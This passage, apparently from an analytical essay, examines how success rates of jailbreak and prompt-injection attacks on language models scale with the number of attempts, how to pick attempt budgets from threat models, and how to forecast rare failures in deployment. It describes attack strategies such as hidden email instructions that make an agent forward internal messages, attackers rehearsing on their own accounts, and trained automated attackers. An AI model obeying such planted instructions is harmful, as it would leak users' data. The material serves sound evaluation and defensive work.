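where $\nu$ is the exponent of the power law and $\mu$ is the rate of an additional exponential decline. They derive this formula from the assumption that $p$ has a minimum above zero, so that even the safest request fails occasionally. For small values, $\mu$ is practically equal to that minimum. If the minimum is 0.1%, the exponential factor hardly matters at 100 attempts and dominates at 10,000.

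Halder and colleagues tested this on Llama and OLMo models, using AdvBench and other benchmarks, with Mistral 7B as the judge. The curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent sharply under attack, while the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law. They conclude that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

Biroli explains such crossovers differently. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once the attacker has made enough attempts to break almost all the others, the curve for the whole list is just the curve for that request, which is exponential. The three groups in the first table behave this way after 1,000 attempts. In Biroli's data, smaller random subsets of the requests crossed over earlier than larger ones, as this explanation predicts.

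Errors by the judge can produce the same bend. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs on every request, no request can have a measured $p$ below 0.1%, and the measured curve has to turn exponential around 1,000 attempts. Something similar happened on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, where the crossover came at about 110 attempts under Granite's labels. Biroli read a sample of 97 outputs that only Granite had flagged on the 20 hardest requests and judged 2 to be harmful. Under the stricter HarmBench labels, the crossover didn't appear within 10,000 attempts, and the fitted law predicts it at about 20,000.

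This is a good reason to distrust an exponential crossover seen on a few hundred requests with one automated judge. But Biroli hasn't refuted Halder and colleagues, because he says his model doesn't cover attacks that build an optimised string step by step, and those attacks produced their crossover. A strong attack could plausibly give every request some minimum chance of success, while random noise leaves a few requests with almost no chance.

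### How far apart the predictions are

The table extends the curve under each of the three laws, assuming that 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and that the exponent at that point is about 0.5. For the drifting exponent, the assumed rise is 0.25 per tenfold increase in attempts, similar to Biroli's measurements on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. For the crossover, the assumed $\mu$ is 0.001.

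| Attempts | Constant exponent | Drifting exponent | Exponential crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.0001% |

The predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts are 93.7%, 95.3% and 97.4% under the three laws, so the choice of law matters little for estimating how often a determined attacker succeeds. It matters much more for a claim that some requests cannot be broken. At 10,000 attempts, a developer with 5,000 forbidden requests would expect 100 to remain unbroken under the first law, about 32 under the second and none under the third.

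The usual test sets are too small to separate the first two laws by counting unbroken requests. With 159 requests, the laws predict that about three and one, respectively, will remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance. More attempts on the same requests would help little, since the curve would soon depend on one or two of them. A test with several thousand requests could separate the laws, and would also show whether a crossover moves to larger $n$ as the list grows, as Biroli's explanation requires, or stays fixed, as a true minimum would imply.

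Such a test needs fewer attempts than its limit suggests, because a tester who is only counting unbroken requests can stop trying each request after its first confirmed success. If the constant exponent in the table were right, a test with a limit of 10,000 attempts per request would use fewer than 500 on average, because most requests break early. A person should confirm the successes on the hardest requests, where false alarms matter most. On open models, testers could also use importance sampling to estimate the smallest success probabilities and the shape of the distribution near zero without waiting for successes.

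Under all three laws, the success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase, which rules out requests that never break. But if a deterministic filter catches every wording an attack can produce for a request, that request has a $p$ of exactly zero, and the curve levels off below 100%. After 10,000 attempts, such a request looks the same as one with a $p$ of one in a million. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, 35 of the 159 requests were still unbroken at that point, and the data could not show how many of them would eventually have broken.

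## Choosing the number of attempts

An attacker's success rate keeps rising with the number of attempts, so a worst-of-$n$ rate means little without a justification for $n$. That justification should come from a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they want and what means they have. The most important factors are the resources each attempt takes, whether attempts can be automated, whether the attacker sees the result, and whether each attempt can build on the last.

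### From an attacker to a number

Money and time limit the number of attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At those prices, an attempt with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 2.8 cents, so 100 dollars buys about 3,600 attempts. An attempt against an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might use 100,000 input tokens of files and web pages and 5,000 output tokens. That attempt costs a dollar, so 100 dollars buys only 100. For a person typing by hand, the main limit is time. At one attempt a minute, they can make 180 attempts in three hours.

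Using the worst-of-$n$ rate to measure an attacker's gain also assumes that they can pick out the one harmful output. This is easy with song lyrics, but someone who has collected 100 different answers to a technical question, only one of them correct, may not know which to trust. The worst-of-100 rate then overstates what they have gained. An attack that makes an agent transfer money doesn't require the attacker to identify the successful attempt, because the transfer takes effect whether or not they notice it.

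How much an attempt achieves depends partly on whether it adapts to earlier responses. Ten prompts that each respond to the previous refusal may achieve more than a hundred written without seeing any responses.

| Who | Attempts at one target | Sees the result? | Adapts? | Suitable figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1 to 3 | Yes | Rarely | Per-sample rate |
| Persistent person | 10 to 200 | Yes | Yes, by rewording | Worst-of-$n$ rate for an evening's work |
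| Scripted attacker | 1,000 to 10,000 or more | Yes, with an automated judge | Often | Worst-of-$n$ rate for a stated budget |
| Attacker who plants text | 1 or a few per victim | Often only if it works | Between campaigns | Per-attempt rate and number of victims |

The ranges are rough, and a provider that closes suspicious accounts can cut them short.

### One attempt per victim

The last row of the table describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), a document on how the company tested the model, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction for the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

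Each recipient then faces one attempt, while the attacker makes a thousand. The attacker can expect two victims at a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, and 31 at 3.1%. For the same average, the chance of getting any victim depends on how success rates vary between emails. If every email had a 0.2% chance in every inbox, the attacker would get at least one victim 86% of the time. If one email in 500 worked in every inbox and the others never did, an attacker who sent everyone the same email would have only a 0.2% chance of getting any victims, but would get all thousand if it worked.

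An attacker can improve on this average by practising. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is reasonable for an agent that a company has built for itself, but less convincing for a product with a public subscription, because an attacker can open an account, try hundreds of emails on their own agent and send the victim only one that worked. The relevant figures are then the worst-of-$n$ rate for the practice attempts and the rate at which an email that worked once works again.

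### The Claude Opus 5 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports injection results at several attempt counts. One set comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. People wrote the attacks in a competition, and they tended to work on more than one model. The last column below shows how often at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed if each had the one-attempt success rate.

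| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Equal-odds prediction for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 at one attempt and 10 times as vulnerable within 15 attempts. Both ratios are correct, so how much safer Opus 5 is depends on the number of attempts. The testers ran the Claude models without additional safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference is unlikely to explain Opus 5's lead.

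The card's coding test used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier models. When Opus 5 used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons in writing before it acts, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

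If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, we would expect

$$1-(1-0.0056)^{200} \approx 67\%$$

of the scenarios to fall, or 27 of them. Under that assumption the count would nearly always land between 21 and 33, so bad luck for the attacker can't explain a result of 13. The successes must have been concentrated. The 13 scenarios shared 45 successes, about 3.5 each, and the other 27 had none. Scenarios probably differ in how vulnerable they are, as requests do in jailbreak tests. It is also possible that Shade repeated similar ideas within a scenario, so that its 200 attempts were worth far fewer separate ones. Anthropic published only the totals, which fit both explanations. The difference matters for the 27 scenarios that held, because a new attack might break them if Shade had merely been repeating itself.

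In the computer-use test, the model operates a graphical interface, and Shade again had 200 attempts per scenario. Its success rate per attempt was nearly the same, at 0.54%, but it broke only 1 of the 14 scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successes came in that scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If attempts had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, Shade would have broken about nine.

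The browser test allowed ten attempts per scenario, and the coding test allowed 20 times as many. Without safeguards, 3.70% of browser attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios (8.5%). The corresponding share of scenarios for coding was 32.5%, but it would have been much lower after ten attempts. The formula for stored attempts gives a worst-of-10 rate of 5.3% if the 45 coding successes were spread as evenly as possible over the 13 scenarios, and 3.6% if 12 scenarios had one success each and the last had 33. At ten attempts, then, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in a larger share of scenarios in the browser than in coding. The published percentages suggest the opposite order only because the numbers of attempts differed. The tests also used different attackers, so this doesn't prove that browsing is riskier.

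### Rankings that depend on the unit

In the same card's computer-use test, whether Opus 4.8 looks safer with or without thinking depends on the unit. Attacks succeeded in 7.14% of attempts with thinking and 6.21% without, so thinking made the model slightly easier to attack for someone with one try at a randomly chosen scenario. But with 200 tries per scenario, attacks succeeded at least once in 7 of the 14 scenarios with thinking and 9 without, so thinking made the model harder to attack for someone with that many tries.

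The September card has a similar reversal between two models. Two of 2,800 computer-use attempts (0.07%) succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, while five of 2,800 (0.18%) succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise.

The Opus 4.8 reversal is not much more reliable. The gap between 6.21% and 7.14% is 26 successful attempts, so a rise of 13 percentage points in one scenario's success rate would produce it. A single success can also switch a scenario from safe to broken. A scenario with a success rate of 0.35% per attempt has about an even chance of being broken within 200 attempts, so a second run of the same test could go the other way. In the same table, when Anthropic added filters that look for injected instructions, Opus 4.8's attempt rate with thinking fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken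 scenarios rose from 7 to 8. A filter is unlikely to make an attack easier, so the eighth broken scenario is probably due to chance.

Claims about scenarios outside the test are weaker still. If the 14 scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, 7 broken scenarios would mean the true share could be from 23% to 77%, and 9 would mean it could be from 35% to 87%. Even a test with no broken scenarios would leave a 95% upper bound of 19%. More attempts per scenario can't narrow these ranges. A developer who wants to rank two models by scenarios needs hundreds of scenarios. The developer should also publish the success count for each one so that readers can calculate the rate at other values of $n$.

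### What the attacker did before the count began

Gray Swan also ran Shade on Opus 5 for the September card, in the same 40 coding scenarios and with the same 200 attempts in each. This time 2.68% of attempts succeeded and 27 scenarios fell, compared with 0.56% and 13 in July. The main change was in the system under test. Gray Swan now left on the product's blocking classifiers, which hand requests that look like hacking to the older Opus 4.8. That model handled 57% of the requests that received a valid response, and it is easier to attack. (The September card also corrects an error: for the Claude 5 models, the earlier Shade runs labelled "without thinking" had in fact used thinking. Anthropic doesn't list Opus 4.8 among the models affected.)

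Gray Swan then tried a new version of Shade, which it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. With thinking on and no injection filters, the results were:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

For Opus 5, better preparation by the attacker raised the success rate per attempt from 2.68% to 90.93%, with $n$ fixed at 200. Those 200 attempts exclude the ones Shade made during training. A threat model for a single attacker who has to do this training should include the training attempts in the budget. If somebody could publish or sell a trained attacker, later users would need almost no preparation, and the success rate per attempt would describe their position better than a budget that includes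 training.

Anthropic calls the threat model behind these tests deliberately permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test. The 90.93% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often real injections succeed, but it shows that the low rates in July depended heavily on the attacker's strength.

### Who reports by attempt count

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute reported that the average success rate of agent-hijacking attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its test rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate with 25 attempts would have been almost 100%.

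Anthropic has since regularly included such figures in its cards. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With safeguards on, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts on the same model succeeded. VentureBeat found no such breakdown in the cards for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

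OpenAI's more recent figures are averages per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an August 2026 update in which indirect attacks, those hidden in material that the agent reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on its sibling Terra and 2.94% on Luna. The order was reversed on Gray Swan's benchmark in July, where the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The two tests used different attacks as well as different units, so it is unclear from the published figures which difference caused the reversal. Success rates within 15 attempts on OpenAI's own test would help to settle this.

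*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says that OpenAI reported a single figure of 97.13% for the model's robustness to indirect injection. If this is also an average per attempt, 2.87% of attempts succeed. The chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts at a scenario succeeds, averaged over scenarios, could then be anywhere from 2.87%, if attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the others, to 35%, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. A company that expects persistent attackers can't tell from the reported figure whether its risk is near the low end or the high end of that range.

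Currently, the easiest way to compare developers by attempt count is a shared benchmark. By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time on Fable 5.1, 9.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% on most of the rest. The success rate against Opus 5 was 4.8% on this version, up from 2.0% in July, so figures from the July and September cards shouldn't be ranked together. Anthropic also left out models that the competitions had targeted, because attackers had tailored their attacks to them. This makes the comparison fairer for the remaining models but excludes some competitors.

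### If everything falls eventually

One might object that a worst-of-$n$ rate measures only how long the tester kept trying. Nearly every model complies with nearly every request if $n$ is large enough, so a tester can produce almost any rate by choosing $n$. The results for the stronger version of Shade partly support this objection. It succeeded against each of the four models in between 36 and 40 of the 40 scenarios, and a buyer could learn very little from those counts.

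The objection holds for a single large $n$ but not for the whole curve, because the attempt rates in the same table still range from 19% to 91%. The average on Opus 5 is so high that more than half of the attempts must have succeeded in at least 33 of the 40 scenarios. On Sonnet 5, this can be true of at most 15 scenarios. An attacker who gets one try would therefore much prefer to face Opus 5, even though attacks on both models succeed in almost every scenario within 200 tries.

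Another way to keep this information is to report the number of attempts up to the first success. The median is more useful than the mean, because the mean is infinite if the attack never succeeds in even one scenario. In the July coding test, all 200 attempts against Opus 5 failed in 27 of 40 scenarios, so we know only that the median exceeds 200. With the stronger attacker, the median would be one attempt.

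Converting attempts into money shows whether a difference between models would matter to an attacker. In the earlier forecasting example, it took about 6,200 attempts per request against the first model, and 800 against the second, for attacks to succeed on 95% of requests. At 2.8 cents per attempt, that is about 174 dollars per request for the first model and 22 for the second. The first is nearly eight times as expensive to attack, but neither sum would stop a determined person. The objection therefore still partly holds, since a curve can separate two systems without showing that either is safe. To show that a system is safe, the developer has to argue that attacking it costs more than a plausible attacker would spend, or that something else will stop the attacker first.

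Expert hours are a suitable unit for attacks that depend on skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and hours of work can measure that difficulty. According to HEAL Security, a security news site, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. If discoveries came at a constant rate per hour, 1,000 hours without one would give 95% confidence that a discovery takes at least about 330 hours on average.

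Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had got past the safeguards with several cooperating agents. Even if his method was universal, it wouldn't contradict the test result, because 500 people who each spend two hours on a new model put in 1,000 hours in a day. The constant rate is also a simplification, since a gifted attacker may achieve as much in an hour as a beginner does in a hundred. A claim in expert hours should therefore say who the experts were, what tools they had and how much they stood to earn.

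### Fixing the number before the test

The 8,000 coding attempts on Opus 5 in July support a success rate of 0.56% at $n = 1$, between 3.6% and 5.3% at $n = 10$, and 32.5% at $n = 200$. If a developer had promised to stay below 5% and could choose $n$ afterwards, it could pass or fail on the same data. A developer could also abuse comparisons between two models, because their curves may cross and it can report a value of $n$ that gives the result it prefers. This can happen without bad faith. Even if two models are equally safe, chance will often put each of them ahead at some values of $n$, and people tend to find reasons for choosing the value that suits them.

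Before seeing any results, the tester should write down the attacker, the budget, the resulting $n$, what counts as an attempt, and whether preparation uses up part of the budget. It helps to record the budget in money or hours as well as in attempts, so that when prices fall, the next tester can recalculate $n$ for the same attacker instead of copying an outdated number.

The tester can still publish the rest of the curve, which requires no extra work once the attempts are on file. The rate at the number of attempts fixed in advance decides whether the model passes, and the rates at other numbers help readers who face a different attacker. If the threat model gives only a range, such as 50 to 200 attempts, the tester should use 200, because a worst-of-$n$ rate that stays under the limit at 200 also stays under it at 50.

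## Estimating failures over a whole deployment

People send language models billions of queries a day, as Angell and colleagues note, so a failure too rare to appear in any test can still happen regularly after release. To make a claim about a whole deployment, a developer has to multiply a very small rate by a very large number of queries, usually without having measured the rate directly.

### The average number of failures and the chance of any

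If a model fails on one query in a billion and receives a billion queries, the expected number of failures is 1. If failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure is 63%. More generally, a model that fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent queries fails at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is small, this is almost equal to $1-e^{-np}$, so it depends only on the expected number of failures, $np$.

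| Failure rate per query | Expected count in 1 billion queries | At least one in 1 billion | At least one in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 99.995% | nearly 100% |

The expected number of failures and the probability of at least one failure are nearly equal when the expected number is far below 1. When the expected number is far above 1, the probability is close to 100%, whether the deployment is expected to produce ten failures or ten thousand.

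The expected count works well for harm that recurs and can be repaired. If a customer-service model wrongly refunds $50 in one of every 100,000 chats, a company with ten million chats a year can expect 100 wrong refunds and set aside $5,000. Knowing that at least one wrong refund is practically certain doesn't help the company.

The at-least-once probability suits a single harm that nobody can undo, such as the publication of a secret. A second leak of the same secret adds little harm, so an average that counts every leak overstates the damage. Deaths are also irreversible, but more than one can occur, so a developer should report both the probability of at least one death and the average number of deaths.

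Aviation engineers have long set limits for single systems by considering whole fleets. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, translate this into about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They don't consider the requirement unreasonable, since an aircraft has many critical systems. Working backwards in the same way, a developer who wants at most a 1% chance of any failure over ten billion queries needs a model that fails on no more than about one query in a trillion.

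### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A test without failures still contains information about how close each prompt came to producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast the risk in a much larger deployment. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw $m$ test prompts from the same population as the deployment queries, and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
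2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, with natural logarithms. A $p$ of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 1,000 has −1.93, and 50% has 0.37.
3. Rank the scores. Roughly $i$ prompts in $m$ reach the $i$-th highest score, so with 1,000 test prompts the top ten scores cover frequencies from one in 100 to one in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$, to the ten highest scores, where $S$ is the share of prompts that exceed the score $\psi$.
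5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, $\psi = -(\log n + b)/a$, and convert it back into a probability with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which $\log S$ becomes a straight line at high scores.

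On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the highest $p$ is one in a million and the tenth-highest is one in 100 million, with the others on a line between them. In powers of ten, $-\log p$ falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, as the frequency falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000. Extending the line gives these forecasts:

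| Queries | Forecast $p$ of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

This is a different power law from the one for best-of-$n$ attacks. Here $n$ is the number of queries in a deployment, each with its own prompt, rather than the number of repeated attempts at each request.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk. The *worst-query risk* is the highest $p$ among $n$ deployment queries, as in the table. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries with a $p$ above a threshold, so a claim about it is a per-prompt claim. In the example, about one prompt in 6.6 million has a $p$ above 1%.

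The *aggregate risk* is the at-least-once probability when the model gives one output to each query. To forecast it, imaginary queries are drawn at random, and each query's $p$ is taken from the test results if it is in the ordinary range or from the extended line if it is rarer. In the example, the average $p$ is about three in 100 million, so a million queries have about a 3% chance of at least one failure. That is ten times the forecast $p$ of the riskiest single query, because many small probabilities add up. About 95% of this risk comes from the riskiest 0.1% of prompts, where a test of 1,000 prompts has roughly one data point. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whether the line continues beyond the test data.

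### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues ran the prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual values.

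The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores $\psi$. Jones and colleagues call the simpler method log-normal because it makes $-\log p$ log-normal, whereas in Biroli's law $p$ itself is log-normal.

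| Measure | Mean error, line through the top ten | Mean error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 powers of ten | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.3 powers of ten is a factor of 20. If a forecast of 1% is off by that much, the true aggregate risk is either 0.05% or 20%, and a developer would make very different decisions at those two levels. For worst-query risk, if 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten and the average error was 1.7, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of these misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter, since the plotted values range from 10<sup>−40</sup> to 1.

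The values were so small partly because the researchers measured the probability of one exact sentence for each substance, which they could compute in a single pass. A model can give the same information in many other words. In a more realistic check, they drew 100 or more outputs for each of 10,000 prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). When no test prompt had a $p$ above 50% but a deployment prompt did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. This is good evidence that the method works on ordinary samples of output, but the simulated deployments contained at most 10,000 queries.

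The method also worked on prompts that were not attacks. The researchers wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with a power-seeking or similar option. The method's estimates of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may be weak evidence of what a model does when it acts freely.

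### Where the line can mislead

In all these experiments, the test prompts and the deployment prompts came from the same source. Real users bring new subjects, languages and tools, and *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that models receive more varied inputs in deployment than in testing. A developer can reduce this gap by testing on prompts that resemble real use, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's deployment simulation loses resolution when events are rare enough. A developer therefore needs both realistic prompts to match deployment and extrapolation to estimate the rates of very rare failures.

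Attackers make the same problem harder. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who never change their approach, but real attackers look for whatever works. Their prompts then come from a population that didn't exist at the time of the test, and extrapolating further from the old scores cannot describe that population.

The deployments in the experiments were also at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That is true, but a new kind of failure can appear in the larger deployment. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that the model handles badly. A test with a million prompts will probably include none of these, while a deployment with ten billion queries will include about 100.

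This example comes from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which first appeared as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. The paper explains when the forecasts of Jones and colleagues are too high or too low.

Part of the error is due to chance, which tends to make the forecasts too high. The method assumes that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores. Averaged on the logarithmic scale used for the fit, the true frequency is about one in 1,780. For the tenth-highest score, it is one in 105, close to the assumed one in 100. The scores therefore seem to climb faster than they really do, and the extended line is too high.

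Another part of the error depends on whether the true curve bends. The forecast is too high if scores climb more slowly than the line as prompts get rarer, and too low if they climb faster. Leaving a dangerous kind of prompt out of the test always lowers the forecast.

The later version of the paper shows that developers can't count on forecasts to err towards over-prediction, the safer direction, although the first version described this as the typical bias. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were least accurate, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246.

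Those forecasts used only 44 test prompts, far fewer than a careful developer would use. On a broader set of WildChat prompts, with 5,000 in the test and 50,000 in the deployment, forecasts for four out of five other scores were too high on average. So whether forecasts are too high or too low depends on the prompts, the behaviour and the sizes of the two sets. A developer can measure the error by forecasting from a small part of the test data to the rest, but this check can't measure the error for deployments larger than the whole test.

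### Training a model to be easier to forecast

No forecaster can predict failures on rare prompts if the scores on common prompts contain no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. An adjustment could reduce this error by making the model worse, so they let each prompt influence training only when this would lower that prompt's risk.

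They tested this method on a password game, in which a small model must not reveal a password and a few rare prompts are especially likely to extract it. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of about 8. Training the model directly to protect the password reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, although it lowered the worst-case risk about as much as this method did. In a first run on a larger model, the squared error fell by a factor of only 1.4, but that run was a poor test of the method because the model's failures were not rare even before the training.

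The results on real prompts are weaker. In one series of runs on the toxic WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models the researchers checked answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum rightly don't count those runs in favour of their method. With a gentler version, the model still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and the squared error fell by a factor of 3.3 at the median, or about 1.8 for the error itself.

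The method also needs a training pool that contains the rare kinds of prompt. In the password game, the held-out passwords were new, but the researchers built the prompts for them in the same way as the training prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the training would help with a kind of attack missing from the pool. A developer who uses the method should keep whole categories of prompts out of training and check the forecast on those.

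### How many clean tests a very low rate requires

Engineers of critical software faced the same problem before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. A tester could expect to wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure on a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

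For a language model to have a 1% probability of failing at least once over ten billion queries, its failure rate must be one in a trillion. By the zero-failure bound of $3/N$, a tester needs about three trillion independent outputs with no failures to establish this rate with 95% confidence. These would cost more than 80 billion dollars at the earlier price of 2.8 cents per attempt. The test would be 300 times as large as the deployment, whatever the deployment's size. Testing at scale therefore can never establish a 1% risk in advance unless a test costs far less than a use.

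Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. Somebody who knows nothing about a system except that it has worked for a time $t_0$ should give it a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of working for a further time $t$. After any period without failures, there is thus only an even chance of another period of the same length. In terms of queries, a million clean outputs would give a 0.01% chance that the next ten billion are also clean. To raise that chance to 99%, the tester would need 990 billion clean outputs.

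The formula is too pessimistic for anyone who already has good reasons to trust the system. But Littlewood and Strigini show that those reasons must supply nearly all of the confidence. If an observer wants even odds of a million failure-free hours and can test for only 1,000, they must already believe the odds are close to even before the test begins.

In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the same two researchers add that cheaper computing has made much longer tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment matter more in such tests. In a test of three trillion outputs, the main doubt would be whether the judge could recognise a handful of real failures without raising so many false alarms that the failures were lost among them. The retrospective also rejects the common belief that the 1993 paper set a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on how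 much testing is feasible and what other evidence exists.

### Three ways around the limit

Fixing each failure as it appears is a slow way to reach a very low failure rate. Frequent faults tend to cause failures first, so each repair removes a rarer fault than the last and improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system that was repaired this way. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average time to the next failure.

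Another way is to combine several imperfect protections and multiply their failure rates. If a model produces a harmful output once in a million queries and a filter misses one harmful output in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a billion, provided that the filter is no worse on the outputs that get past the model's training. Software engineers tried this idea with several versions of a program, written by separate teams. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. A query in an unusual language or an elaborate disguise could likewise defeat both a model and its filter, and the combined rate could then be as high as one in a million.

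Showing that joint failures are rare enough requires as much testing as showing that failures of the whole system are rare enough. Butler and Finelli give the example of two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumes that the versions fail independently will estimate the joint rate at one failure in ten billion hours, which is 1,000 times too low.

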